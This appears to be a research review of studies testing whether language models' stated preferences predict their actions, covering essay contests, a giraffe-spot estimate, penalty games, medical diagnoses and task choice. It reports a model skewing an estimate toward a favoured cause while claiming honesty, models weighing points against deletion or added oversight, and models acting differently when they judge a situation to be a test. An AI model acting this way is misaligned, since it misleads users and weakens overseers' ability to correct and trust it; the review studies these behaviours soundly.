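One explanation is that the preferences are too weak to affect how a model writes. The experiment puts a rough limit on their effect. On the log-odds scale, the upper end of the interval for preferred outcomes is $\ln(0.536/0.464) \approx 0.14$, while the instruction to try hard had an effect of $\ln(0.768/0.232) \approx 1.20$. So a preferred outcome probably had at most about an eighth of the effect of the instruction.

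This limit applies to the prizes on offer, which were mostly good. Outside the policy domain, even the low-ranked outcomes involved saving people or animals. Someone who would rather fund a hospital than a donkey sanctuary might still write her best essay for the sanctuary. But Zhou and Ackerman also compared prizes with a competition that had no stated outcome, and more highly valued prizes didn't produce better writing in that comparison either. Their result for harmful outcomes leaves open the possibility that models lower their effort when the outcome is bad enough.

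The models may also have doubted that anyone would save 1,000 lives because of an essay. The harmful outcomes are some evidence against this, since they affected essay quality and were presumably no easier to believe. But a model trained to avoid contributing to harm might write a worse essay whether or not it believed the offer. Disbelief could be a bigger problem in newer models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to have treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5.

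The instruction to try hard improved the models' work in 25 of the 28 combinations, which makes it harder to argue that they were already writing as well as they could. But the instruction may have changed how they interpreted the user's request. It made the incident reports 66 words longer on average and led models to use rarer words, and judges tended to favour both. A model could be putting full effort into the task as it interprets it, and write differently only when the prompt changes that interpretation. Slama and colleagues make the related suggestion that training models to be helpful creates a strong pressure to do well regardless of who benefits.

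We also shouldn't expect a general attitude to predict every specific action. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out that broad personality traits only weakly predict particular behaviours in people, and that asking people whether they intend to do something specific predicts that behaviour substantially better. Preferring that a policy pass is very different from intending to write a better translation because of it.

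### When the answer decides the outcome

Preferences seem to have more influence when a model can get what it prefers by changing its answer slightly. In an experiment from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for the most accurate estimate possible of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that a donation will go to a good cause if the estimate is above some threshold and to a bad cause if it is below. Other prompts reverse the rule.

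Most models gave estimates that favoured the good cause. In one example, the good cause would benefit only if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate of 40 million or less. It calculated 54 million, revised this several times, and settled on 36 million, while repeatedly stating in its summarized reasoning that it was being honest. Qwen models more often admitted favouring the good cause.

Three differences between this experiment and the writing competition could explain the different results. The estimate determines where the money goes, whereas a better essay only improves the odds of winning. A model can also change an uncertain number with very little effort. Finally, the choice here is between a good and a bad cause, while in the competition it is between two good causes of different value.

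But most of these tests don't show that a questionnaire predicts behaviour, because Betley and colleagues often inferred the models' values from the biased answers themselves. Their experiment on leisure activities is an exception. They asked models which activities they preferred, then in a separate conversation asked them to choose at random between two activities for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred. They did so even when they had a clock they could have used to make a random choice. In a smaller exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

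The donations in the giraffe test were fictional. In the leisure test, the choice had no consequence for the model because the activity was for the user.

### Trade-offs in games and scenarios

Another approach is to make a model give something up. In *Beyond Mimicry*, a model chose 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points, but choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as deletion or more human oversight. The prompt gave the penalty's severity on a scale from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, choosing 2 earned free time.

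Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the three points when the rating for deletion was 4 or lower and gave them up when it was 5 or higher. Claude Opus 4.1 avoided deletion at any rating above zero but took the points even when the penalty was the most severe shutdown. Only 5 of 48 combinations of model and penalty were meaningfully coherent by the study's criteria.

That count is probably too low, because a model is counted only if its choices change without any reversal across the 11 ratings. The researchers collected 50 answers at each rating, so sampling noise alone can cause a reversal. For example, GPT-4o gave up the points more often as the restriction on its capabilities became more severe, a trend described by a smooth curve with a slope of −0.73 in log-odds. A model that followed that curve exactly would be counted only about a third of the time.

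No model was deleted or restricted, so the answers show only how models weigh points against descriptions of penalties. Models might act differently to avoid a real penalty.

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' answers to general questions of principle with their choices in specific scenarios. A model might say whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then decide whether a self-driving car should swerve into one or two pedestrians to save five. The study used 23 principles and ten wordings of each. For GPT-4.1, the share of answers favouring a principle differed by an average of 37 percentage points between the general question and the scenarios. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average difference was 36 points.

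Some of these differences aren't contradictions. One general question is whether people put attractiveness above money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model plays Peter and chooses which of two women he likes. A model can answer that most people care about looks and still give Peter different tastes. Gu and colleagues call the scenario answers revealed preferences, but, as Wang and colleagues point out, the scenarios were hypothetical and the models faced no consequences.

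Games give more direct evidence that questionnaires and choices can diverge. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used three social dilemmas, in which the best choice for one player can be bad for the group. Models' answers to questions designed to measure their preferences showed more concern for others and the environment than their choices in the games did. Preferences and decision tendencies estimated from one game were more useful than those answers for predicting choices in another, similar game.

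### The costs implied by medical decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models to diagnose patients from clinical data. A model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability $p$ that the patient was ill. The researchers then looked for the costs that best explained its decisions:

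$$\text{diagnose: } (1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad \text{rule out: } p\,c_{FN}, \qquad \text{defer: } c_{D}.$$

Here $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ the cost of missing an illness and $c_D$ the cost of deferring. Suppose these are 1, 4 and 0.5. At a 30% probability of illness, the expected cost is 0.7 for diagnosing, 1.2 for ruling out the illness and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. It should rule out the illness when the probability is below 12.5% and diagnose it when the probability is above 50%.

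The researchers also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how many of its decisions each set of costs could explain:

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, true probability supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |
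| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |

The models described their priorities inaccurately, usually exaggerating how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm. The fitted estimates of those priorities have an advantage in this comparison, since the researchers chose them to match the decisions. In some settings, models also deferred almost every time, and assuming that they always defer would explain those decisions just as well. It would help to know how often the fitted estimates predict decisions better than the best fixed answer does.

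Telling models the true probability of illness made their decisions more orderly, but also changed how bad those decisions implied each outcome was. Models became less willing to defer, as if deferring had become worse. The probability should affect which decision is best, but not how bad each mistake is. This result fits the view that the question helps construct the preference, though a model may also take a stated probability as a hint that it should decide rather than defer.

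Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to use. The costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often by too much or too little. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, they moved in the wrong direction in 25% of settings. Stating a model's own values in its instructions may not work much better. When Mahajan and colleagues tried this, models' choices often matched their stated values less well than without the instructions, including for all the Claude models.

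The models in the medical study made decisions instead of describing preferences, but the diagnoses affected neither a patient nor the model.

### Choosing which task to do

The experiment by Wang and colleagues is the clearest case of a model facing the consequence of its choice, because the model had to start the task it picked. In this experiment, the measured preference predicts an action almost by definition, since choosing the task is the action. Whether a model does better work on a task it prefers is a separate question.

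Anthropic also reports task preferences in its system cards, which describe the testing of new models. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of that part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had models choose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 artificial tasks. The best predictors of a model's choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Mythos Preview's choices correlated more strongly with difficulty than any other tested model's. It was also the first model to show a statistically significant preference for tasks with more agency, meaning complex work that it could explore on its own.

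Wang and colleagues classify the preferences in Anthropic's system cards as revealed, which by their definition means the models faced the consequences of their choices. They also note that the cards cover only Claude models and five task features. The latest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, may add little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the card's section on model welfare, the topic under which Anthropic had discussed Mythos Preview's preferences.

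### Keeping to a plan

An agent that manages a budget or a software project makes many choices in a row. Together, these choices may defeat the agent's purpose even if each one looks sensible. An agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out its plan unless new information gives it a reason to change the plan.

The Allais choices provide a two-step example. A woman has a 34% chance of getting through the first step of a lottery, and otherwise wins nothing. At the second step, she chooses between $2,400 for certain and a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. Before the lottery starts, planning to take the certain money gives her a 34% chance of $2,400, and planning to gamble gives her a 33% chance of $2,500. Like most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants, she prefers the 33% chance of $2,500, so she plans to gamble. But if she reaches the second step, she takes the certain $2,400.

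An expected utility maximizer with fixed utilities would keep to the plan. If the utility of nothing is zero, planning to go for the larger prize means that

$$0.33\,u(2500) > 0.34\,u(2400) \quad \Rightarrow \quad \tfrac{33}{34}\,u(2500) > u(2400).$$

The second inequality is the condition for choosing the larger prize at the second step, so reaching that step gives her no reason to change her mind.

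A trader could exploit the woman who does change it. She starts with a ticket that pays $2,400 if she gets through the first step. She pays him a dollar to swap it for one that gives her the gamble instead. If she gets through, she pays another dollar to swap back, which leaves her with her original ticket and two dollars less. She can protect herself by sticking to her plan, or by foreseeing the second swap and refusing the first. We therefore can't tell from isolated answers whether a chooser would lose money this way.

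The studies above provide only fragments of evidence about sequences:

- **Earlier choices:** Gu and colleagues report that when a general question and its scenarios are in the same chat, a model often tries to stay consistent with its earlier answer. They used separate chats to avoid this and don't give the size of the effect.
- **Future choices:** *Beyond Mimicry* told models that they were playing the final round. A model that avoided shutdown only to earn more points later should then have stopped avoiding it. The study found patterns that this motive alone couldn't explain, but with only ten answers at each level of severity.
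- **Long tasks:** The agentic tests by Slama and colleagues involved several steps, but measured whether a model succeeded, not whether it made the same trade-offs at the beginning and the end.

Wang and colleagues mention exploitative trades as a security risk for models without stable preferences, but they measured cycles across separate choices and didn't offer models a series of trades. None of the studies above tested whether a model would pay for a series of trades that led back to the option it started with.

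A model that can see its earlier trades might detect the loss and stop trading, even if its separate answers form a cycle. An agent that starts each task in a fresh context could not do this without a record of what it had already given up.
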